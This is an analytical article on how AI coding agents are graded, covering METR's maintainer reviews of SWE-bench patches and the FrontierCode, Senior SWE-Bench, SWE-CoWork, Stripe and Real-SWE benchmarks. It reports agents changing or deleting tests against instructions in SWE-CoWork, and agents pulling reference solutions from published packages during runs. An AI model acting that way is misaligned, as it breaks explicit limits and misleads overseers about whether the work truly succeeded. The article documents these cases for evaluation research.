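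Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 68% of good patches, 10% of bad ones and 40% of an agent's passing patches, then the share of the agent's passing patches that are good is (40 − 10) / (68 − 10), or about 52%. METR's method would give 59%, so this assumption favours the agents.

A different assumption works against the agents. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests, although many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject valid work. To check this, maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. The sample is small and METR did not draw it at random, so the true share could be as high as 19%. Even then, the agents' uncorrected acceptance rate would rise by only about 8 points. Aggarwal and Hu credited far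 more failed patches when they regraded them with looser tests, but maintainers might still reject a patch that passes looser tests.

The corrected gap also varied widely between projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest's standards are unusually demanding or just its reviewer was.

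### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection. Either the patch did not properly resolve the issue, or it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue.
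- Claude Opus 4 got few additional patches accepted. Many tasks on which its predecessor had failed the tests now had a patch that passed them and fell short only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, which shows that the gap is not just a lack of polish. This fits results from studies that added tests to the benchmark, such as Wang and colleagues' estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong. Maintainers can find such errors by reading the code, even when no test triggers them.

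Rejections for code quality are easier to dispute. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". Opinion certainly plays a part, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. But the same maintainers accepted only 40% of the agents' passing patches. General strictness would have lowered both rates, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

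METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The uncorrected gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, which implies that about 59% of the agents' passing patches met the lower standard, compared with about 85% of the human patches. Disagreements over finishing touches therefore explain some of the rejections, but many of the agents' patches needed more substantial work.

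The differences in code quality were large enough to change the order of the models. METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons, which are the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 based on test results (39 minutes versus 35) but a shorter one based on the maintainers' reviews (2 minutes versus 4). Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on both measures, with 50 minutes and 8 minutes. These figures are imprecise because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

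### One attempt and no chance to revise

The most important objection to the comparison is that the agents had only one attempt. METR compared their first submissions with reference patches, the final versions of human work that had been through a project's review process.

METR acknowledges this. It would be fairer to have maintainers review the first versions of human pull requests. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about the study, wrote that they would not be surprised if maintainers accepted fewer than half of those. If that guess is right, much of the difference between the agents' 40% and the human 68% could come from revision.

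How much the objection matters depends on how the score is used. Someone who wants to know how many issues an agent can finish unattended should count first submissions, since no reviewer will be there to help. For a team that reviews every patch, the total time until a patch is ready to merge is a better measure, and METR suggests comparing agents and people on that basis. METR's earlier repair estimates, a crude first attempt at this measure, suggest that a passing patch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet still left about a third of the human work to do, not counting the time a reviewer spends finding the faults.

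Agents can also review their own work before anyone else sees it. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which a model wrote a patch and then reviewed it using a prepared guidance kit. On 405 tasks, the patch passed the hidden tests both before and after the review, but the model changed 86 of those patches during the review. Some changes concerned unusual inputs, such as data with a dimension of length one. The test result changed on only 10 of the 500 tasks, so a benchmark score would barely reflect the extra work. No maintainer judged the changes, so it is unknown whether they made the patches more acceptable.

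Several other conditions of METR's study may have affected the result:

- The maintainers might have recognised some human patches, which are part of their projects' public history. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the corrected gap too large.
- Without automatic checks, they could have missed faults that a test run would have exposed, or rejected sound code because they could not confirm that it worked. The net effect is unclear.
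- METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches or told the maintainers to ignore them. This spared the agents some criticism that a real reviewer might have made.
- The instruction to overlook missing tests was probably the biggest concession to the agents. All four passing patches in the August study had inadequate tests, and many projects would send a patch back for that alone.

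The overall effect of these conditions on the result is unclear. The chance to revise would probably have helped the agents most, while the usual requirement that patches include tests would have hurt them, at least until a reviewer asked them to add tests.

### Whether acceptance is catching up

METR also fitted straight lines to the five models' results by release date. The corrected acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For Sphinx and pytest, the difference was more than 20 points a year, but for scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. METR treats these results as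 weak evidence.

Even a reliable difference of this kind would not mean that passing patches were getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 40% of passing patches. When a model's test score rises from 40% to 70%, its acceptance rate rises from 16% to 28%, and the gap between the two rates grows from 24 to 42 percentage points.

METR's published trends imply that the average test score rose by about 28 points a year and the uncorrected acceptance rate by about 12.5. If maintainers had accepted a constant 40% of passing patches, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 11 points a year, which is quite close. These data cover only five models, but they suggest that agents were finishing more tasks because they passed more tests, while the share of passing patches that maintainers would accept stayed about the same.

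The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* is more pessimistic about the same data, concluding that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the maintainers' acceptance rates: a steady upward slope, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a flat line. It tests each description by fitting it to all but one of the data points, predicting the missing one, and repeating this for every point. The flat line had the smallest average squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the slope (0.0129).

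The data cannot support that conclusion. The three errors correspond to typical misses of about 10, 11 and 11 percentage points, so the descriptions performed almost equally well. With so few points, each one strongly affects the estimated slope, so a flat line can easily predict better even if the true rate is rising. Taken literally, the flat line's better score would also rule out the improvement in late 2024 that the author considers possible.

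A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out that the five models included mid-sized ones as well as flagships, which could hide a trend. The commenter also noted that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a clear advance, were missing.

According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers behind the METR study, argues that even a tenfold gap of this kind will soon close because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, closing it would take 10 to 20 months. Becker's argument depends on maintainers' acceptance following test results with a delay. If maintainers instead keep accepting the same share of passing patches, better test scores alone will never close the gap. If that share stayed at 40%, even a model that passed every test would get only 40% of its patches merged at the first attempt.

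### Evidence on newer models

A repeat of the study with current models would help settle this, but METR's *Notes*, its running list of research updates, included no such repeat as of mid-November 2026. The newest model whose patches the maintainers reviewed, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers collected 6,728 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, all run in GitHub's Copilot command-line harness. The models scored between 64.0% and 89.4% on the benchmark. The researchers split each patch into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the hidden tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

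By this measure, newer agents pad their fixes no more than people do. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches for the same tasks. The typical agent patch changed 2.3 times as many lines as the human one, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. Agents edited a test file in 81.5% of the patches. When the researchers planted small bugs in the finished code, the agents' new tests caught 68% of them, while the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77%.

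These figures suggest that at least one of the most common faults in METR's first study has become rarer. METR waived the requirement for tests for the models of 2024 and 2025, but that requirement would probably disadvantage current agents much less. The comparison of unneeded code is less certain. Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter check that used the developer's patch as the standard for correct behaviour, and on that check the agents were 4.5 points behind the developers. The check probably favours developers, since it compares their patches with themselves.

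A patch can also be poor even if all of its code is needed. The comma patch described earlier would get a perfect score for necessity, because it changes a single line and the test for the reported bug fails without that change.

Larger tasks may be harder for agents. On DeepSWE, where most tasks call for new features, code made up 58% of the agents' extra edits, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents and developers left similar amounts of unneeded code on DeepSWE, but models with higher test scores tended to leave more. On SWE-bench Verified, test scores and the amount of unneeded code had no clear relationship.

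## Benchmarks that grade whether code could be merged

METR's four maintainers read 296 patches, and judging newer models the same way would require maintainers to read more. Two benchmarks published in the summer of 2026 are designed to avoid this. Experts write the criteria for an acceptable change once per task, and software applies them to any number of patches. Senior SWE-Bench reports correctness and quality separately. The four leading models produced working code in 54% to 62% of runs, but only 35% of runs also met the quality criteria. FrontierCode combines correctness and quality in one score, and the best model scored about 46% when the current version came out in October.

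### How FrontierCode checks a patch

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives METR's findings as one reason for building it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects. The agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

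The grading program runs hidden tests, as in SWE-bench. It also runs commands, such as the project's build and style checker, and requires each to finish without an error. This catches the formatting and style errors that were common in METR's first study.

FrontierCode also grades the agent's own tests by running them on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail. In the earlier comma example, a test that `read_tags("red, blue")` gives two clean tags would count because it fails on the old code. A test that used `red,blue` would pass on the old code, so it would not show whether the fix works. Django's reviewers apply the same rule by hand. The check is weaker for new features, because a test that calls a new function fails on the old code regardless of what it compares. The check also needs to be paired with one that confirms the test passes on the new code, or a test that always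 fails would be accepted.

Fixed hidden tests can reject a valid patch because of a name it uses, as happened in the Pylint task with `get_annotation`. For open-ended tasks, Cognition built mutagent, a tool in which a language model edits the tests, or the code they run on, to match the names and wording that the agent chose. The tests then run as usual. The model could edit too much and repair a real fault.

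Scope limits are meant to stop an agent from making unnecessary changes. A maintainer can list the files a patch may touch or must delete, and cap the number of files and lines it changes. A judge model can also check that an edit stays within one part of a file, such as a single function.

A judge model assesses whatever is left by applying a plain-language question to the patch, such as whether the code follows the project's usual design. The score must reach a set threshold. Lu and colleagues list no separate check for documentation, though a maintainer could add one to a judge model's instructions.

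### Blockers and the weighted score

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a fault that would stop a merge, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits outside the permitted scope. Non-blockers cover matters like readability. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, the weights add up to 1, and *pᵢ* is 1 when the patch meets the criterion and 0 when it does not, then

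score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker, and otherwise score = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*.

Suppose the blockers carry 70% of the weight and two non-blockers carry 20% and 10%. A patch that misses only the smaller non-blocker scores 90%, while a patch that misses only one blocker scores zero.

In practice, blockers determine most of the score. In a June post on X, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 cleared all the blockers in 57.6% of its runs on the full set of tasks and scored 53.8%. Its passing patches therefore earned about 93% of the available weight on average, and the non-blockers lowered its score by less than four points.

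Lu and colleagues describe one task in which working code failed a blocker. It comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The agent has to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` and always prints to standard error, the channel that command-line programs use for messages about problems. It must then use the helper for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines, and these caused the trouble. The two versions below use invented messages:

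```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";

// The form that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently chose
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to standard error (`std::cerr`), so no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But the second version works only as long as the helper and `std::cerr` write to the same place. If a developer later changed the helper to write warnings to a log file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

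The objection is sound, and the instruction to use the helper for every warning arguably supports it. But the fix is trivial, and a reviewer would probably ask for it in a one-line comment. FrontierCode gives this patch the same score as one that doesn't compile. Its scores, like METR's acceptance rates, measure what an agent can deliver without revising its work after review.

### Scores in three versions

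Cognition reported its first results on three nested sets of tasks: the 50 hardest (Diamond), the 100 hardest (Main) and all 150 (Extended). It ran each model five times at every reasoning-effort setting and reported the average for the best setting. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%.

Because the sets are nested, the three figures also give a rough score for each third of the tasks. The Main score is the average of the scores on Diamond and the next 50 tasks, so Opus 4.8 must have scored about 2 × 34.3 − 13.4 = 55% on that middle group and, by the same reasoning, about 87% on the easiest 50. For Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model at the time, the scores from hardest to easiest are about 4%, 28% and 79%. These estimates are approximate because a model's best effort setting may differ between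 sets. Even so, Opus 4.8 evidently met maintainers' written criteria on most of the easier tasks, and the 13.4% that Cognition emphasised is its score on tasks chosen for their difficulty.

Two revisions followed within five months. Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to any run in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a largely rebuilt benchmark at the end of October. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and include security patches and performance work. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

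Version 2.0 also has 43% more blockers, many of them about thoroughness, which is Cognition's word for requirements that the description leaves out but a competent developer would infer from the instructions and the code. For example, a bug report may name one place in the code when the same bug exists in a parallel place. The comma patch misses a parallel bug in this way. These criteria are in tension with the limits on scope, because an agent has to work out which unrequested edits the maintainer would want and which would count as meddling.

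Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions. The figures for version 1.1 are for the Main set.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of the earlier score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
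| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

These scores can't be combined with the June results to show a trend. In order of version, the scores are 34.3% for Opus 4.8, then 54.6% and 45.5%, both for another model. The drop therefore doesn't reflect a change of model, and the earlier rise is hardly more informative because both the model and the benchmark changed.

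The gap between the best and worst models grew from 11 points to 28 in the new version. Grading errors could explain some of the overall drop in scores, since every extra blocker is another chance to reject a good patch by mistake. If a good patch has a 98% chance of clearing each blocker, it clears all 10 blockers 82% of the time and all 14 blockers 75% of the time. But such errors would lower all the scores by roughly the same proportion, and Opus 5.5 kept 83% of its earlier score while Kimi K3 kept only 40%. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects real differences in how well the models handle larger and less fully described tasks.

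Opus 5.5 is no longer the strongest model available. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra above it on a general index that gives FrontierCode 2.0 a 15% weight. The best current score on FrontierCode may therefore be higher than 46%.

### The six gates of Senior SWE-Bench

FrontierCode's single score doesn't show how often a patch worked and failed only on quality. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), built with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes it possible to count those patches separately. Its 100 tasks come from pull requests made to 12 open-source projects in February 2026 or later. Most of the people who wrote them had at least 100 earlier contributions to the project. About half of the tasks on the public list involve investigating bugs or performance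 problems, and the rest involve designing and building features and migrations.

The instructions are written like a message from a colleague. One sample bug report takes 549 characters to explain that a database backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system, while a sample from SWE-Bench Pro takes 5,888 characters for a different task. A short message leaves the design to the agent, which makes fixed tests harder to write. Henry Ehrenberg, the lead researcher, gives the example of a feature that lets one evaluation contain several steps in Harbor, a tool for running AI evaluations. Harbor's developers put the steps in a directory called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked equally well, and a test that looks for `steps` would fail a good solution that used `phases`.

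Each patch has to get through up to six gates, described on the benchmark's main page, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, and in Ehrenberg's talk.

| Gate | What it examines | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests | Behaviour that experts could specify in advance, such as old features that must still work | Both rates |
| Validation agent | New behaviour, with tests written to fit the submitted patch | Both rates |
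| Task rubric | Criteria specific to the task, applied by a judge model | Tasteful rate |
| Bloat | Padding in the patch | Tasteful rate |
| Codebase practice | Fit with the project's style, patterns, libraries and documentation | Tasteful rate |
| Relative taste | Economy, approach and craftsmanship compared with the expert's reference patch | Tasteful rate |

The validation agent, which Snorkel AI uses for feature tasks, is the most unusual of these. An expert first writes a recipe that describes what to test without specifying names or interfaces. For the Harbor feature, the recipe includes checking that several steps run in order and that their results combine correctly. After the coding agent submits its patch, the validation agent reads the recipe and the patch and writes test scripts that use the names the coding agent chose. A judge model reviews the scripts and can send them back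 for revision or discard the run. The final scripts run as ordinary programs, with no model involved.

Snorkel AI limits what these tests may check. They can cover behaviour requested in the message and established practices that affect how the code functions, such as using the project's existing login system. They can also cover general good practice when there is no defensible alternative. For example, an interface that might return 20 million records has to limit how many it sends at once, even if the message doesn't mention it.

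Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, grade codebase practice and relative taste, and Snorkel AI averages their scores. A patch passes if it scores above 2 out of 5, which Ehrenberg compares to getting better than a D at school. This standard is much lower than matching the expert's version.

### Working code that fails on quality

The basic solve rate is the share of runs that pass the first two gates, and the tasteful solve rate is the share that pass all six. Both come from the same runs, so differences between tasks cannot explain the gap. Claude Fable 5.1 had a basic rate of 57.9% and a tasteful rate of 34.7%, so 60% of its working patches also met the quality criteria.

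| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Working patches that passed on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

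Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, 53% of the working patches also passed the quality check. This share varies enough between models to change comparisons based on correctness alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash have the same basic rate, but Opus 4.8 has twice the tasteful rate. GPT-5.6 Terra produces working code less often than Claude Opus 4.7, but acceptable code considerably more often.

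The published percentages correspond to about 95 graded runs per model. Fable 5.1 produced about 55 working patches, of which 33 passed on quality. With a sample that small, the true share of its working patches that would pass on quality could be anywhere from about 47% to 72%. The four-way tie at the top of the leaderboard is therefore not evidence of a ceiling, and most small differences in the table could be due to chance. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash is too large to be chance.

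In METR's data, maintainers appeared to accept a roughly constant share of passing patches as models improved. Results from Senior SWE-Bench suggest that this may have changed. The share of working patches that passed on quality rose from 41% for GPT-5.4 to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus, it rose from 39% in version 4.7 to 69% in 4.8, then fell to 56% in Opus 5, which solved many more tasks. Some of that drop may come from the extra tasks, if they were harder to solve neatly. The models also ran at different effort settings, and judge models rather than maintainers graded the patches, so the rise is encouraging but not yet well established.

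Scores from different dates, like those from different versions of FrontierCode, need to be compared with caution. In July, Claude Fable 5 led with a tasteful rate of 29.1%, but its rate on the later leaderboard is 34.7%. Either the settings, tasks or grading changed, or scores vary a good deal from run to run.

### How far the grades can be trusted

Both benchmarks depend on judge models, which can misread code or prefer a style that the project does not share. Cognition and Snorkel AI have each tried to limit these problems. Lu and colleagues use ordinary tests wherever a program can check the result and keep judge models for more subjective qualities. Each task author must also try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then write a valid but unusual solution to see whether it fails. Cognition has Devin look for further loopholes. The author then writes four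 solutions meant to score at different points between 0% and 100%, to test whether the rubric can rank mediocre work as well as tell good from bad.

Lu and colleagues report that this reduced errors by 81%, but they describe the figure in one place as a reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks. Either would be a large improvement in judging correctness. If SWE-Bench Pro's tests pass a wrong patch 8.5% of the time, as Datacurve estimated, an 81% reduction would leave 1.6%. But Lu and colleagues define misclassification in terms of correct and incorrect solutions, so the figure is no evidence that the judge model's verdicts on style match a maintainer's.

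Snorkel AI runs the validation process three times on the reference patch, which must pass every time, and three times on an empty patch, which must consistently fail. This removes badly broken tasks but can miss moderate unreliability. A process that wrongly failed good patches 10% of the time would still pass the reference patch in all three runs 73% of the time. The two patches are also the easiest cases to tell apart, so Cognition's four graded solutions are a better model for testing how the process handles solutions of intermediate quality.

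Snorkel AI reports setting the thresholds for the taste gates against human reviewers' judgements, but not how often the judge models agreed with the reviewers. The judges come from Anthropic and OpenAI and may favour those companies' models, since the three Gemini models have the lowest shares of working patches that passed on quality. But GPT-5.4 is one of the judges, and only 41% of its own working patches passed on quality, so a simple preference for familiar code doesn't explain the pattern well. An analysis with a judge from a third company would help to show whether the judges are biased.

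Human reviewers' standards vary too. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, and another maintainer might have accepted the `LOG_WARNING()` patch. One reasonable way to handle this is to have the project's own maintainer write the criteria, since that person would decide whether to merge the code. Snorkel AI handles it with the low threshold, which should avoid most disputes about finishing touches.

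A rubric that takes 40 hours to write may be stricter than an ordinary review. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's audits often found subtle faults in the merged code, and in one case a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project. Some of the original human changes would presumably fail the benchmark Cognition built from them.

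The lack of a human score is therefore the most serious gap in both benchmarks. METR had one and could use it to correct its results. Neither Cognition nor Snorkel AI has published how often competent developers' patches would pass on a first attempt. If 90% would pass on FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 would be at about half the human level, and if 50% would, the model would be nearly level with people. The Harbor feature suggests that an expert's first attempt could well fall short. Its developer recalls a maintainer noticing during review that each step needed its own health check, which tests that the setup has worked before the step begins.

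Both publishers have evidence that the tasks are possible. Cognition's researchers solved a random selection of tasks to check that the instructions and grading were fair. Snorkel AI wrote a second version of each task with more guidance, and agents solved all but about five of these. About half of the ordinary versions had a tasteful solve rate of zero in July, although at least one agent had produced working code for most of those.

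Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to stop models from learning the answers, so outsiders can't read a rubric and decide whether a blocker is reasonable. It does let other model developers use the evaluation. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the 132 tasks of version 2.0 three times each in its own harness and got 46% for Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, within a point of Cognition's figures. However, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% in that harness and 19.3% in Cognition's table, so the harness or the exact release may matter more for some models. The agreement on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shows that the scores are reproducible, but not that the criteria are right, since both sets of results depend on them.

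Snorkel AI publishes half of its tasks and keeps the other half private. It chose the two halves so that models scored about the same on both. If a model later does much better on the public half, it may have seen the answers. An agent could also copy the reference patch during a run, and the copy would probably clear every gate. Ehrenberg reports that agents cut off from GitHub could still install the project's published package and take the code from there. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* uses Cognition's scanner and judge model to find FrontierCode 2.0 runs that reached solution material, and scores those runs zero.

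Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Snorkel AI sells data for training and evaluating models, so it benefits if current models look deficient. Cognition sells coding agents and ranks its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% for the model on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. Seven weeks later, Cognition published the new version's results, and SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models.

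Cognition deserves credit for publishing that result. It could mean that SWE-2 was tuned to the older benchmark, or that SWE-2 does relatively worse on harder tasks in general. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that Cognition does not control, SWE-2 beat Fable 5.1 by 92.8% to 91.4% on version 2.1 but lost by 27.3% to 55.8% on the much harder version 4.

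## Benchmarks that require a whole assignment to be completed

FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench put the agent's instructions in a single message. A developer in a company often has to collect the requirements from colleagues and old documents first, and then meet all of them together. Three benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 grade whole assignments, and they vary in how much the agent has to find out for itself. On SWE-CoWork, the hardest of them, the two best models passed about 63% of the tests that show the requested change works, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Either figure can mislead, because the test pass rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed across assignments, and the completion rate doesn't count work that is nearly done.

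### SWE-CoWork's simulated company

In *SWE-CoWork*, Lei and colleagues (2026) built 101 assignments from 101 real code repositories in 11 programming languages. Each assignment places the agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent starts from a handoff text of just over 200 words, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German IT site KIberblick. It can also consult a project board, documents, chat histories and old merge requests. On average, six colleagues hold the requirements that matter, and some of the evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to work out what to build, build it, test it and write a handover note.

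On average, an assignment's reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of production code in 60 files, more than 25 times the size of the average reference patch in SWE-Bench Pro. An assignment counts as complete only if all of its private tests pass.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
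| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, and so learned only about 2% of the requirements they held. There are too few completions to rank the top two models, since 8 out of 101 is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 15%.

### Where the requirements went missing

Lei et al. tracked individual requirements through the runs of Claude Opus 5.5. On average, 93% of the model's first questions about an item on the project board went to the colleague responsible for that item. Yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Part of the loss came from dropped questions. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, the model never returned to the question.

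Cornelißen reports that 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement concerned one the agent already knew about but did not implement properly. In 49 runs, the agent stopped before finishing the assignment. In 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests, agents changed or deleted test code anyway, weakening a project's main protection against regressions.

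To separate the two kinds of loss, Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Both models' pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's rate reached almost 79%, which cut its failures by about 43%. But neither model completed more assignments. On this evidence, missing information explains a good part of the failed tests but few of the unfinished assignments, although a rise of a few points in completion could have gone undetected in a sample this small.

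*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares agents that received the whole specification at once with agents that received it in steps. Of 61 tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 36 with the full specification and 42 in steps, while Kimi K3 completed 24 with the full specification and 33 in steps. Perhaps a long list is harder to keep track of than a series of short ones. Working in steps presumably also gives an agent more chances to revisit the program, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of list length.

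SWE-CoWork's simulation and analysis both have limits. One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all 26 colleagues, and real colleagues might volunteer a requirement that the agent forgot to ask about, or explain one less clearly. GPT-6 Astra classified the behaviour in Opus 5.5's runs, and the paper describes the links between behaviour and results as exploratory. The breakdown of lost requirements also covers only Opus 5.5, so other models may lose them in different places.

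### Payment integrations and private company code

In November 2026, the payments company Stripe published a test in which agents connect a business's software to Stripe's services. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) describes 69 scenarios, such as building a checkout page, billing customers by usage or splitting a payment between a marketplace and its sellers. Another agent plays the user. The scenarios are well specified, so the agent being tested has much less to find out for itself than in SWE-CoWork.

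Prasad and colleagues ran 14 pairs of model and harness, each with and without a Stripe plugin that supplies guidance on the company's products. Across all runs, the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs met every necessary criterion. Averaged across the 14 pairs, scores were 75.8% without the plugin and 80.6% with it, and the share of runs that met every necessary criterion was 25.3% without it and 33.4% with it.

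The strict rule also spreads the models further apart. With the plugin, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 86.2%, a gap of about 4 points. Their strict pass rates were 52.9% and 36.0%, a gap of 17 points. Each strict pass rate comes from two runs of the 69 scenarios and could easily be off by 8 points, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Stripe wrote the criteria and has an interest in how developers use its products. Prasad and colleagues want agents to choose current interfaces over older ones, but an integration that uses an older one may still take payments correctly for now. Other outdated choices are more serious. Without the plugin, GPT-6.1 Sol used a parameter that Stripe had recently removed. The plugin cut the share of outdated parameters in the agents' calls from 7% to 1.3%, so better documentation fixes much of this problem. Even so, two-thirds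 of the runs with the plugin missed at least one necessary criterion.

*Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from private company codebases that Specific Labs licensed. Because the code is private, a model is much less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Each of eight model-harness pairs attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved the task in 38.8% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%.

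Ten tasks are a very small sample, and repeated runs do not make up for that. If a model solved each task either every time or never, its 80 runs would give no more information than one run of each task. A score of 40% would then be compatible with a true rate from 17% to 69% on a wider set of such tasks. Specific Labs also calls its prompts "slightly underspecified", though it requires that everything the grader checks be discoverable from the instructions, the code or the surrounding tools. Because the code is private, outsiders cannot verify much of this.

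### How requirements multiply

One Real-SWE task shows how many requirements a short instruction can hold. A company's invoices are going out without tax, and the agent has to repair the billing service before Monday. On a rough count, the paragraph of instructions contains ten requirements:

1. Some businesses set their own tax rate, and the service must apply it.
2. For others, an outside tax authority service must price each invoice by the buyer's location.
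3. Some businesses collect no tax.
4. An exempt customer pays none, whichever business sends the invoice.
5. Each pricing request needs both addresses, the invoice lines and the product category.
6. The request must go to the test or the live version of the authority's service, depending on the account.
7. If the authority refuses an address, the service must report that and still issue the invoice.
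8. The invoice must show the rate, the tax and the total.
9. After payment, the service must file the sale under the invoice's number.
10. Invoices between European parties must show both tax registrations.

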